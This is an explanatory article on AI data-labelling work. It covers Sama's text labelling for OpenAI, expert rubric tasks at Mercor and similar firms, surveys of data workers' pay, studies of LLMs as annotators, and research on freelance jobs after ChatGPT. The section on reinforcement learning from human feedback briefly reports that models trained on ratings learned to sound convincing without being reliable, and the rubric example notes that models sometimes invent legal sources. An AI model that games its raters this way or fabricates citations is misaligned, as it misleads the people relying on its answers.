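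*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME, draws on payslips, hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. About three dozen people labelled passages of text in three teams, which dealt with sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and some needed careful judgement. One labeller asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if the victim later seemed to consent, and the document Perrigo saw contains no reply.

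Sama disputed much of the workers' account.

| | Workers and documents | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could only attend group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

The most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, had a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, or about $170. They also received about $70 a month because the material was explicit, plus commission for speed and accuracy. A junior labeller could take home $1.32 an hour, less than the $1.52 minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time, although the minimum wage is presumably before tax.

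OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a price of $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the labellers took home. Sama said the price also covered infrastructure, benefits, team leaders and the analysts who checked the labels, so the difference was not all profit. Without a breakdown of those costs, outsiders cannot calculate how much Sama earned from the work.

How much a labeller earned per passage depends on the disputed workload. If OpenAI paid $12.50 for each labeller's hour, a shift cost it $112.50, of which a junior labeller took home about $11.90. That works out to 17 cents a passage at Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift, and less than 5 cents at 250.

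All four workers said the job had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic account of bestiality committed in front of a child. Accounts from four people out of about 36 can't show how common such harm was, and those who suffered most may have been the most willing to talk. The evidence on pay is stronger because it includes payslips. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse any of the material without penalty.

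In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI, and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. A billing document listed some as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began, while OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication and it had never wanted the illegal images. Sama then cancelled all its OpenAI contracts, ending the project eight months early. The four workers said managers instead attributed the cancellation to a TIME investigation into Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

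Most of the labellers moved to other work without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that the staff did the job to support their families.

### Sama after 2022

In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop text labelling and content moderation and concentrate on images. That May, more than 150 moderators who worked on content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union in Kenya, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Moderators had also sued Meta, and in September 2024 a Kenyan appeal court allowed their case to continue, according to Conflict of Laws.

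Sama still depended heavily on one customer, Meta. In April 2026, after Meta ended a large contract, Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Most of them worked on that contract (TechCabal, *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*). Sama said it had paid its teams living wages and provided full medical benefits and on-site counselling, Tech-ish reported.

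Seven months later, Sama was winding down and liquidating its assets, according to a letter to creditors reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). The company cited lawsuits, and the loss of the Meta contract probably contributed too.

Sama always presented itself as a way out of poverty and claimed that workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) revisits that claim. Sama also said it wanted people to move on within two years, so much of any increase would have come from later employers. To credit Sama with any increase, one would need to know what similar people who never worked there earned.

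### From drawing boxes to writing marking criteria

Much early labelling required attention more than expertise. Labellers drew a box around every person in a photograph to teach a car to recognise pedestrians, or chose a category for each passage of text to teach a filter to recognise abuse. The client could write down the rules, give the same item to two people and compare their answers.

Labelling each example with one correct answer doesn't work well for a chatbot, because a question can have many good answers. Developers therefore paid people to write sample replies for the model to imitate. They also showed people two of the model's answers and asked which was better. A developer can use thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then use its predictions as scores for training the chatbot. This method is called reinforcement learning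 from human feedback. Labellers now had to write well and check facts, and they often disagreed, as the contractors on the WebGPT project did.

People can easily prefer an answer that sounds good but is wrong. According to Dzieza, AI companies began to worry that models trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable enough for real work. Programming was an exception because a computer can test code by running it, which it can't do with a financial analysis or an advert. A model can therefore learn to program by trial and error, without a person judging each attempt.

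AI companies pay professionals to write tests for their models. Each item in a rubric, or list of marking criteria, describes one part of a good answer that can be checked separately. Someone who has never done the job would struggle to write a rubric, because they don't know what an experienced person would look for. The work has also become harder as models have improved, because a model learns little from a question it already answers perfectly. Some projects accept only "stumpers", questions that the current model fails. To write one, a labeller needs knowledge that the model lacks or has to find a weakness that isn't obvious.

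People still do simple labelling, though models now do part of it. Dzieza met a former online tutor who plays one-minute conversations at a tenth of normal speed and marks, to the millisecond, when each speaker starts and stops. Firms also recruit people with more education than the tasks need. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a vendor had sought biology experts and then given them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees.

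### What a rubric task contains

Suppose Mercor hires a housing lawyer. She first writes a request a real client might make: "I moved out of my flat in Ohio five weeks ago and my landlord still has my deposit. Write him a letter." She then writes a rubric, which lists what a good reply should contain and gives each item points. This rubric is invented, and a real one would be longer.

| Criterion | Points |
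|---|---|
| States that the landlord had 30 days to return the deposit or itemise deductions | 5 |
| Checks whether the tenant gave the landlord a forwarding address in writing | 4 |
| Mentions that a tenant can claim damages equal to the amount wrongly withheld | 3 |
| Keeps the letter under 300 words | 1 |
| Cites a law or court case that does not exist | −5 |

The maximum is 13 points. A reply that gets everything right except the forwarding address scores 9, or 69%. One that also invents a court case scores 4. The penalty for inventing a case matters because models sometimes invent sources, and an invented case could impress a rater who isn't a lawyer. A person or another AI model can mark the replies, and the developer can use the scores to train its model to give better answers.

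If the task calls for an ideal answer, which the industry calls a golden output, the lawyer also writes a letter that would earn full marks. She may have to explain each step of her reasoning so that a model can learn from that too. If the task calls for a stumper, she changes the facts until the model makes a mistake, perhaps by having the tenant leave halfway through the lease. Other workers then check her rubric. Dzieza reports that each of these tasks took hours on Katya's first project.

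Some projects simulate a whole office, which Mercor calls world-building. A team of bankers or consultants gets its own email accounts and calendars and produces a hundred or more files about an invented business decision, such as whether a mining company should start building data centres. Another team uses the files to set problems for a model. One worker recalled working 16-hour days, several in a row, to make the documents.

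### The firms and the demand

Mercor began in 2023 as a site that matched engineers abroad with technology companies. It switched to training data after AI developers kept asking it for experts, and investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025. The company told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators and former McKinsey project leaders. These workforce figures come from the firms' own marketing.

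According to Contrary Research, applicants to Mercor have a 20-minute video interview with an AI system about their CV and skills. They can retake the interview up to three times. Some roles also require a written exercise in judging a model's answers against a rubric.

Demand has grown on open marketplaces too. *In-Demand Skills 2026* (Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu, 2026) reports that spending by Upwork's US clients on AI data annotation and labelling rose 154% from 2024 to 2025. The figure measures freelancers' total earnings from this work, so it doesn't show whether more people had work or whether hourly pay rose. The report doesn't give the dollar total, which could still be a tiny share of the $4 billion of work Upwork handles a year, because skills needed only $100,000 in yearly earnings to qualify for the ranking.

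### Advertised rates

Advertised pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which collects adverts from AI training platforms, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For roles open to US residents, the median was $90 an hour in maths and science. The median for safety testing, where workers try to make a model misbehave, was also $90, although it was $50 on one platform, Mercor.

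The table shows the highest and lowest median pay among platforms for several professions. It covers every country where the platforms hire, so some of the gap reflects differences in local wages.

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
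| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised over four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same broad kind of work. The work may still differ, since "law" can mean anything from checking a contract's wording to inventing a case that the best available model gets wrong. The figures also count adverts rather than workers, so a role at $300 an hour with a single opening could count as much as one at $20 an hour that takes on hundreds of people.

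### Sudden starts and cancelled projects

Katya's first Mercor project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for the deposit on a flat. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday, with an induction call 45 minutes after she signed. Managers on that project announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and workers dropped whatever they were doing to claim some before they ran out. Another group received tasks at 7pm without knowing how long they would last. Dzieza quotes one member of that group asking colleagues whether it was safe to go to sleep.

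Pay often fell as projects went on. Katya's third project resembled her first but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to stump the model in the same amount of time. Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed described rising demands, shorter time limits and lower pay. Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that Mercor ended thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower rates.

Mercor measures working time with a program called Insightful, which monitors everything a worker does on the computer. If the program classifies some of that time as unproductive, the worker may lose pay for it. A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris began switching Insightful off while he read instructions, so that he would seem faster. When he exceeded the time limit on a task, he switched it off and finished the task unpaid. Such unpaid work may make things worse for all workers, because managers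 who see only the recorded times could conclude that the limits are generous.

Time pressure can spoil the data. A retail expert's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the tracking software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a question they would fail to answer correctly. The labelling firms forbid using chatbots this way and say they need the tracking software partly to prevent it, since clients are paying for human expertise.

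### A survey of US data workers

The most evidence on unpaid time comes from a survey that AWU-CWA and TechEquity ran between April and July 2025. They received 160 responses from workers at 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and interviewed 15 respondents. Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the results that September.

Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. The median wage was $14.60 for part-time employees, $21 for full-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors. The report estimates annual earnings of $22,620 by multiplying the overall medians by 52 weeks. This rough figure assumes no time off and covers only one job, but 55% of respondents had at least one other.

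Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Just over half received no pay for taking qualifying tests, and 26% received none for training. Vendors had suspended 31% of respondents at some point, usually without pay. Most respondents had a time limit for each task, and more than half of those who did said the limits were often too short for accurate work. One Telus rater described having five paid minutes to judge whether a video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours.

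The sample isn't representative of the whole trade. The organisers advertised the survey on social media and through worker networks, and people with complaints are more likely to answer a union's questions. In the introduction to TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, the organisers told respondents that one aim was to help build worker power. Some of the figures also come from very few people. The contractors' median is based on 21 people, and the report gives two different figures for their share of the sample, 19% and 23%. The survey is good evidence that unpaid waiting happens at several large vendors, but weak evidence of how many US data workers experience it.

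The $15 median is consistent with the much higher rates in adverts, because the adverts include specialist jobs that most respondents couldn't get. Many respondents rated search results or checked chatbot answers for large vendors.

### Pay per hour actually spent

A worker's real hourly pay is their total earnings divided by all the hours the job took. For someone with the survey's median wage and hours, weekly pay is 29 × $15 = $435. With eight more hours of unpaid waiting, it becomes

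$435 ÷ 37 = $11.76 an hour

or 22% less than the stated wage. In Missouri, where the minimum wage was $13.75 in 2025, less than three hours of unpaid waiting a week would bring the figure below that level. Only 22 respondents had worked out their own hourly pay with waiting time included, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at times.

A professional on $50 an hour can lose a larger share. In this invented example, a project lasts two weeks.

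| Activity | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Application, AI interview and qualifying test | 4 | $0 |
| Tasks on the clock | 40 | $2,000 |
| Work with the tracker switched off | 6 | $0 |
| Waiting at the computer for tasks | 15 | $0 |
| **Total** | **65** | **$2,000** |

She earns $30.77 an hour for all the time she spends, 38% less than the advertised $50. If the client cancels after ten paid hours, and the waiting and untracked work shrink in proportion, she makes $500 in about 19 hours, or $26 an hour. Her rate falls because the four hours it took to get in are spread over fewer paid hours. A longer project or paid waiting time would bring her closer to $50.

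Even this calculation leaves out the weeks between projects. Chris waited months for one to restart, and staying ready to begin at any moment makes it hard to take other work. Sama's labellers earned far less, but their monthly salary covered slow days too. Their risk was losing the job when a client left.

### Why people take the work

Many labellers like parts of the job. Respondents to the US survey valued working from home and choosing their hours, and some said illness, disability or caring for relatives ruled out most other jobs. About a third reported a disability. One rater had moved back to online work after catching COVID three times in a campus job. Another, in Pennsylvania, worked while her daughter played or slept, because she couldn't afford childcare. Several had made friends with colleagues they knew only online. *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the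 Caribbean*, a survey of 100 crowdworkers in 16 countries by Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues, found that they took pride in their work.

The professionals usually say they do the work mainly for money, but some also enjoy the tasks. Katya found her first project interesting and well paid, and said it felt like having a real job. Training AI was Chris's only income after a television company started drafting episodes with ChatGPT instead of hiring him. Futurism reports that Katie Williams, a video editor who rates clips for Mercor, jokes with friends about training AI to take her job. In the US survey, 36% of respondents believed they were training AI to do their own jobs, and 52% thought they were helping it replace other people.

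Vendors could address many of the complaints, such as unpaid waiting, unexplained suspensions and overly short time limits, without giving up flexible hours. Pay can change as well. In 2023, raters who work on Google Search through contractors won a raise from as little as $10 an hour to $14, with the union's support. One Telus rater in Virginia said the job "could be perfect" if the company dealt with some of these problems.

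## Language models set against paid annotators

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the Zurich researchers Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli gave it the kind of work that clients often post on Mechanical Turk. Their paper, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), used 6,183 tweets and news articles, most about how social media companies remove posts. ChatGPT and the Mechanical Turk workers received the same written instructions for deciding whether a text was relevant, which topic it covered, whether it supported repealing a US internet law, and whether it presented content moderation as a problem or a solution.

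Political science students trained for the task produced the labels used to measure accuracy. ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the Mechanical Turk workers. Each ChatGPT label cost less than 0.3 cents, about a thirtieth of the Mechanical Turk price.

The crowd workers were a weak baseline. Two of them given the same text chose the same label only 56% of the time, compared with 79% for the students. ChatGPT's accuracy in judging relevance ranged from 59% to 83%, on a task where random guessing would score 50%. Gilardi and colleagues also measured accuracy only on texts that two students had labelled identically, which excluded many of the hardest ones. The experiment showed that an early model could outperform cheap labour, but it did not show that the model could replace careful annotators.

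### Newer models and trained people

Recent models come much closer to matching careful human annotators. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The researchers, PhD students in the field, labelled the texts themselves and gave 13 models the same instructions. They scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

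| | Agreement among the three students | Agreement between students and models (oldest model excluded) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies where students agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies where students agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models also had trouble with the same texts as the students. In the first group of studies, the models matched the third student 89% of the time when the other two agreed on a text, but only 66% of the time when they disagreed. Much of the trouble came from vague instructions. After Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one set of instructions, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. Nakamura and colleagues also hired 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the students less than the models did.

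The students had no practice round and never discussed difficult cases, so a trained team would probably have agreed more often. *Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation* (2026) used a similar scale for a specialised linguistic task and reports agreement of 0.78 between two people and 0.60 between GPT-5.4 and those people.

Many clients buy labels only to train a smaller, cheaper program to do the sorting. For that purpose, many slightly worse labels can be more useful than a few good ones. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, tested this on German TikTok comments, some of them hostile to immigrants. Workers from the research platform Prolific cost 8.3 cents a label, and GPT-5.2 cost 0.1 cents. The researchers trained four programs on 3,800 human labels costing $316, and again on almost 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels costing $28.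 Three of the four did better with the GPT-5.2 labels.

This worked best when the researchers split the question in two, asking whether a comment referred to immigrants and then whether it portrayed them negatively. With a single question, GPT-5.2 tended to label any gloomy comment that mentioned immigration as hostile. People had also needed the split, because they agreed poorly on a single question in a pilot.

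### Rare categories, contested judgements and less common languages

Even with two questions, GPT-5.2 labelled too many comments about border control as hostile, at 49 percentage points above the human annotators' rate. These comments were too few to affect the overall scores much, but a client who used the labels to delete posts would have removed a lot of ordinary political argument.

False alarms matter most when the thing being counted is rare. Pinterest uses an LLM to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain. Suppose 1,000 views in a million go to such content. A model that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will report 900 + 999 = 1,899, nearly twice the true number, although it is right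 about 99.9% of views. If people have measured the two error rates on a random sample, Pinterest can recover the true share:

(0.1899% − 0.1%) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.1%

In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), models flagged too many incidents in UK police logs, and some of the mistakes were plausible enough that a casual check could miss them. Getting trustworthy totals required repeated runs, human review and a statistical correction.

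On questions where reasonable people disagree, a model's usefulness depends on what the client wants to know. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found that one model's estimate of a group's view was about as good as the average of three to five people's labels. But *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that training models to reason made them worse at predicting how opinion divides in the cases where people disagreed most, so a client who wants to know how many people would find a joke offensive should still ask people.

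Models are also less reliable in languages with little text to learn from. For *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers and GPT-5.2 graded teaching material in ten African languages. GPT-5.2 usually gave lower marks, and the two differed more in some languages, such as Yoruba and Zulu. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) counts 2,144 African languages and notes that a major benchmark covers only 64, so developers have little to check a model's labels against in the others.

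### How a model that is 96% accurate can reverse a result

A model that labels almost every item correctly can still lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion if it makes more mistakes on one group than on another. In a hypothetical example, a researcher wants to know whether small or large clients more often ask for AI skills in their job posts. An LLM labels 10,000 posts from each group. It misses a tenth of the posts that ask for AI skills and wrongly counts some that say "no AI-written proposals", a phrase small clients use more often.

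| | Small clients | Large clients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that really ask for AI skills | 1,000 (10.0%) | 1,200 (12.0%) | −2.0 points |
| Posts correctly flagged | 900 | 1,080 | |
| Posts wrongly flagged | 450 | 88 | |
| Total flagged by the model | 1,350 (13.5%) | 1,168 (11.7%) | +1.8 points |

The model labels about 96% of the posts correctly, but its errors make small clients appear to ask for AI skills more often. This false difference easily passes the usual test of statistical significance, and labelling ten times as many posts would only make the researcher more confident in it.

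*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) reports a similar result with real interviews. In the experts' labels, one theme came up slightly less often among people whose eldest child was a boy, a difference that could easily have been chance. ChatGPT's labels showed a statistically significant difference in the opposite direction.

In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a small LLM to find the remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn posts. The model wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs but missed 55% of the remote ones. It tended to miss jobs with long descriptions that mentioned remote work only once, and these jobs were better paid. With the model's labels, remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than similar office jobs, but after correction the figure was about 15%. Many clients check a sample of what a model has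 flagged, which would have revealed almost no errors in this case.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,361 hypotheses with human labels and again with labels from 18 models, to measure how often the models' labels led to wrong conclusions. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, more often by missing a real difference than by showing one that didn't exist. Newer models would probably do better. A researcher who wanted to cheat could have reversed 68% of the real differences just by choosing among the models and a handful of prompts.

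### Correcting the result with human labels

The researcher in the example can fix the result by having people label a random sample of posts from each group. Suppose they label 1,000 from each, and the model's mistakes appear in the same proportions as in the full set. Among the small clients' posts, the model missed 10 and wrongly flagged 45. Among the large clients' posts, it missed 12 and wrongly flagged 9. The researcher adds the misses and subtracts the false alarms:

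Small clients: 13.5% + (10 − 45) ÷ 1,000 = 10.0%

Large clients: 11.7% + (12 − 9) ÷ 1,000 = 12.0%

Large clients are 2 points ahead again, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The 2,000 human labels alone would give a margin of 2.7 points, too wide to tell which group is ahead. Reaching 1.8 points without the model would take about 4,500 human labels. At the prices Hakimi and colleagues paid, those would cost about $374, while 2,000 human labels and 20,000 from the model would cost $186. With the model, the researcher therefore needs less than half as many human labels, but still needs some.

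*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) generalizes this correction. The method requires no assumptions about where the model makes errors, as long as the researcher knows each item's chance of being selected for human annotation. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) adds that the estimate can be more precise if the researcher keeps the model's probabilities (for example, 70% yes and 30% no) instead of only its final answer.

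Baumann and colleagues found that such correction methods brought false discoveries down to the normal rate, but made researchers up to 60 percentage points more likely to miss a real effect. Correction also can't fix a bad definition. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) used simulations to show that instructions bias the result if they leave out part of a concept, even when the model hardly ever makes a mistake.

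### Paid workers who use a chatbot

The correction also assumes that the human labels came from people. Suppose 30% of the labels in the sample came from workers who had pasted the posts into a model that makes the same mistakes. The researcher would then correct only 70% of the error, and the large clients' 2-point lead would shrink to about 0.9 points, well within the margin of error.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate of how often crowd workers use LLMs to do their tasks. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words, and received 46 usable summaries from 44 people. To identify summaries written with an LLM, they trained a detector on summaries people wrote before ChatGPT existed and summaries ChatGPT wrote. They also recorded keystrokes and pasting.

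The detector rated 46% of the summaries more likely than not to be machine-written, and 33% at least 98% likely to be. With so few summaries, the true share could plausibly be from 20% to 61%. Keystroke data support the detector, which classed as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. But the task was close to ideal for ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence about quick multiple-choice work. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated LLM use at about 30%. Asking workers not to use LLMs and making it harder to do so, for instance by blocking copy and paste, roughly halved that share.

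Suspected LLM use can differ greatly between platforms. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each. Judging mainly by what people pasted, they suspected LLM use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, but they could not confirm this. All the participants had approval rates above 98%, so a good record on the platform was little protection against suspected LLM use.

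The best evidence on how often online workers use ChatGPT for their submissions comes from workers who shared their chat histories. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, to 712,930 submissions they had made since December 2022. The workers had used ChatGPT for only 1% of these submissions, and the share had not detectably risen in more than three years. Most of the workers (68%) had used it for at least one submission, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted work.

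The true figure could be higher, because most of these workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't collect, and because people who cheat a lot may be less willing to share their records. Still, 1% is so far below the earlier estimates that clients running ordinary surveys on Prolific probably have little to worry about, though those buying written summaries on Mechanical Turk have much more reason for concern.

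Workers who use ChatGPT are rarely caught. Clients approved 99.6% of the assisted work, including all 60 cases where the instructions clearly banned AI and the client had decided whether to pay. Known-answer items are good at catching careless workers, but someone who pastes them into a capable model will usually pass. Sehgal and colleagues recommend looking for suspicious patterns across all of a worker's jobs, which only the platform has the records to do. This is sensible because a few people are responsible for most of the problem.

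### What clients still pay people to label

Models have taken over much of the high-volume sorting of text and images where the rules are clear, the language is common and a few mistakes do little harm. This includes some of the most unpleasant work, such as reading the kind of abuse that Sama's labellers sorted for OpenAI. Pinterest has used a model every day for more than a year, and Dobi and colleagues report that it costs less than a tenth as much as human review and is about 15 times faster.

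The number of labels models produce is a poor measure of how much work people have lost. When Pinterest relied on human reviewers, it measured rule-breaking content only occasionally because reviews were expensive. It now gets labels from a model every day, most of which it would never have paid people to produce.

Pinterest also still needs human labels. Its policy experts label the examples used to test the model, and the company compares the model's results with the majority vote of three human reviewers before launching a new measure. It keeps checking the model after launch. A second LLM would be a cheaper check, but it might make the same mistakes as the first, just as the models all exaggerated hostility in comments about border control.

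Researchers who hire crowd workers now often do so to evaluate models' output. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 155 people, including 100 researchers with experience of crowdsourcing. Of those researchers, 58% had used crowd workers for evaluating models' output, 45% for annotation and 38% for training models. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

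Developers who want a better model have another reason to pay people, because a model trained only on an existing model's labels tends to learn that model's mistakes too. This adds to the demand for lawyers, doctors and other experts. Speakers of Yoruba or Zulu have similarly scarce knowledge, but a worker who sorts English tweets by topic competes with a model that costs a fraction of a cent per tweet.

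## What happened to freelance jobs after ChatGPT was released

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and hardly any clients or freelancers had prepared for it. At launch it could write and translate passably, but it couldn't edit a video. Economists therefore treated the release as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that affects some people but not others. Most used difference-in-differences to compare work that ChatGPT could do with work that it couldn't.

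The effects of AI should show up early on freelance marketplaces. An employer that needs less copywriting may keep its copywriter for years, while a client on Upwork can just stop posting jobs. A freelance job also tends to be one well-defined task, such as proofreading an article, whereas an employee's job mixes tasks AI can do with meetings and other things it can't.

### The first estimates

In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou describe their 2024 study of 92,547 Upwork freelancers. They compared people who sold copyediting, proofreading and other writing services with people in work that the early tools could barely do, including video editing, data entry and administrative support. Relative to the comparison group, the writing group won about 2% fewer contracts a month and earned 5.2% less in the six to eight months after ChatGPT's release, which implies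 that their average contract paid about 3% less.

The losses were still growing when the data ended, and freelancers with the best records on the site lost more than others in the same occupation. Hui and colleagues also found that after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022, contracts and earnings fell by about as much for freelancers who sold images.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) found a much larger effect when they counted job posts. On a large marketplace between July 2021 and July 2023, posts for writing and coding fell 21% relative to manual-intensive work, such as office administration and video production. Writing fell by about 30%, and software and web development by about 21%. Posts for image work fell 17%.

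Categories as broad as "writing and coding" can hide opposite trends. Teutloff and colleagues (2025) used software to sort job posts into 116 clusters of skills, then classed each cluster as work that ChatGPT could replace, complement or barely affect. In replaceable clusters such as writing and translation, demand fell 20% to 50% below its expected trend. Demand for machine-learning programmers rose 24%, and demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The winners and losers of generative AI in the freelance job market* summarises the study.

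*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses data on jobs and bids from a leading marketplace between September 2021 and August 2023. In the parts of the market most exposed to language models, demand fell further than the supply of freelancers, so the average job attracted more bids. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 jobs attract 20 bids each, or 2,000 in total. If jobs fell by 20% and bids by 10%, 80 jobs would attract 1,800 bids, or 22.5 each, and a bid's average chance of winning would drop from 5% to 4.4%. Freelancers would then spend more unpaid time bidding for each job they won, and earnings figures don't include that time.

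In *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) followed workers on another marketplace from May 2022 to October 2023. Web developers did more work and earned more after ChatGPT's release, while translators' work and earnings fell.

A working paper by Siddiq and Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, covers the longest period. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026, and demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7%. Siddiq and Zhang had data on who got hired, but not on job posts or proposals.

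| Study | Marketplace and period | Affected work and comparison | Change in affected work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Upwork, to mid-2023 | Writing services, against data entry, administration and video editing | Contracts per freelancer −2%, earnings −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | A large marketplace, July 2021 to July 2023 | Writing and coding, against manual-intensive work | Job posts −21% |
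| Teutloff and colleagues | A large marketplace, before and after November 2022 | Replaceable skills, against their expected trend | Demand −20% to −50% in clusters such as writing and translation |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues | A large marketplace, September 2021 to August 2023 | Submarkets with high AI exposure, against those with low exposure | Jobs fell, and bids per job rose |
| Qiao and colleagues | A large marketplace, May 2022 to October 2023 | Translation and web development, each against less affected work | Work and earnings fell for translators and rose for web developers |
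| Siddiq and Zhang | Upwork, January 2021 to March 2026 | Categories with high AI exposure, against the rest | Demand about −7% |

### Posts, contracts and earnings

Posts could fall 21% and contracts 2% in the same market because many posts never lead to a hire. The client may find nobody suitable, change their mind or only want to know the price. Suppose clients post 1,000 writing jobs a month and hire for 400 of them. If 210 posts disappear after ChatGPT's release, but only eight of them would have led to a hire, posts fall 21% and contracts 2%. This example is extreme, but clients with small or half-formed jobs are probably the first to try a chatbot instead.

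Hui and colleagues also measured something different because they followed individual freelancers. If a copywriter loses writing jobs but replaces some of them with other work on Upwork, her total earnings there fall by less than her earnings from writing. The average number of jobs per freelancer can also fall by less than the total number of jobs because some freelancers leave. If jobs fall by 21% and 15% of freelancers leave, those who remain have only about 7% fewer jobs on average.

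Job posts on Upwork fell 19.1% in the first half of 2026, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. The value of work on Upwork fell only 4% in the second quarter. Small jobs make up many of the posts but little of the money, so a worker who depended on them could lose most of their income while the total value of work barely changed.

### The comparison group and the length of the study

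Hui and colleagues put data entry in the comparison group, which was reasonable in early 2023. It would be a poor choice now that language models can extract figures from documents, because losses in both groups would make the estimated harm to writers too small. The estimate can also be too small if writers who lose work start bidding for data entry jobs, because they will push down earnings in the comparison group.

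*The Invisible Hand* (Zhu, Tyson and Hui, 2025) covers 1.8 million job posts on Freelancer.com from January 2022 to April 2024. Posts that mentioned generative AI rose from about 15 a day before ChatGPT's release to 29 a day afterwards. But in the paper's model, the release added about 750 AI posts a day, many times more than clients actually posted. A bad comparison may explain this implausible estimate.

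The model compares the number of AI posts with the number of all other posts, which fell by about 736 a day over the same period. Difference-in-differences subtracts that fall:

14 − (−736) = 750

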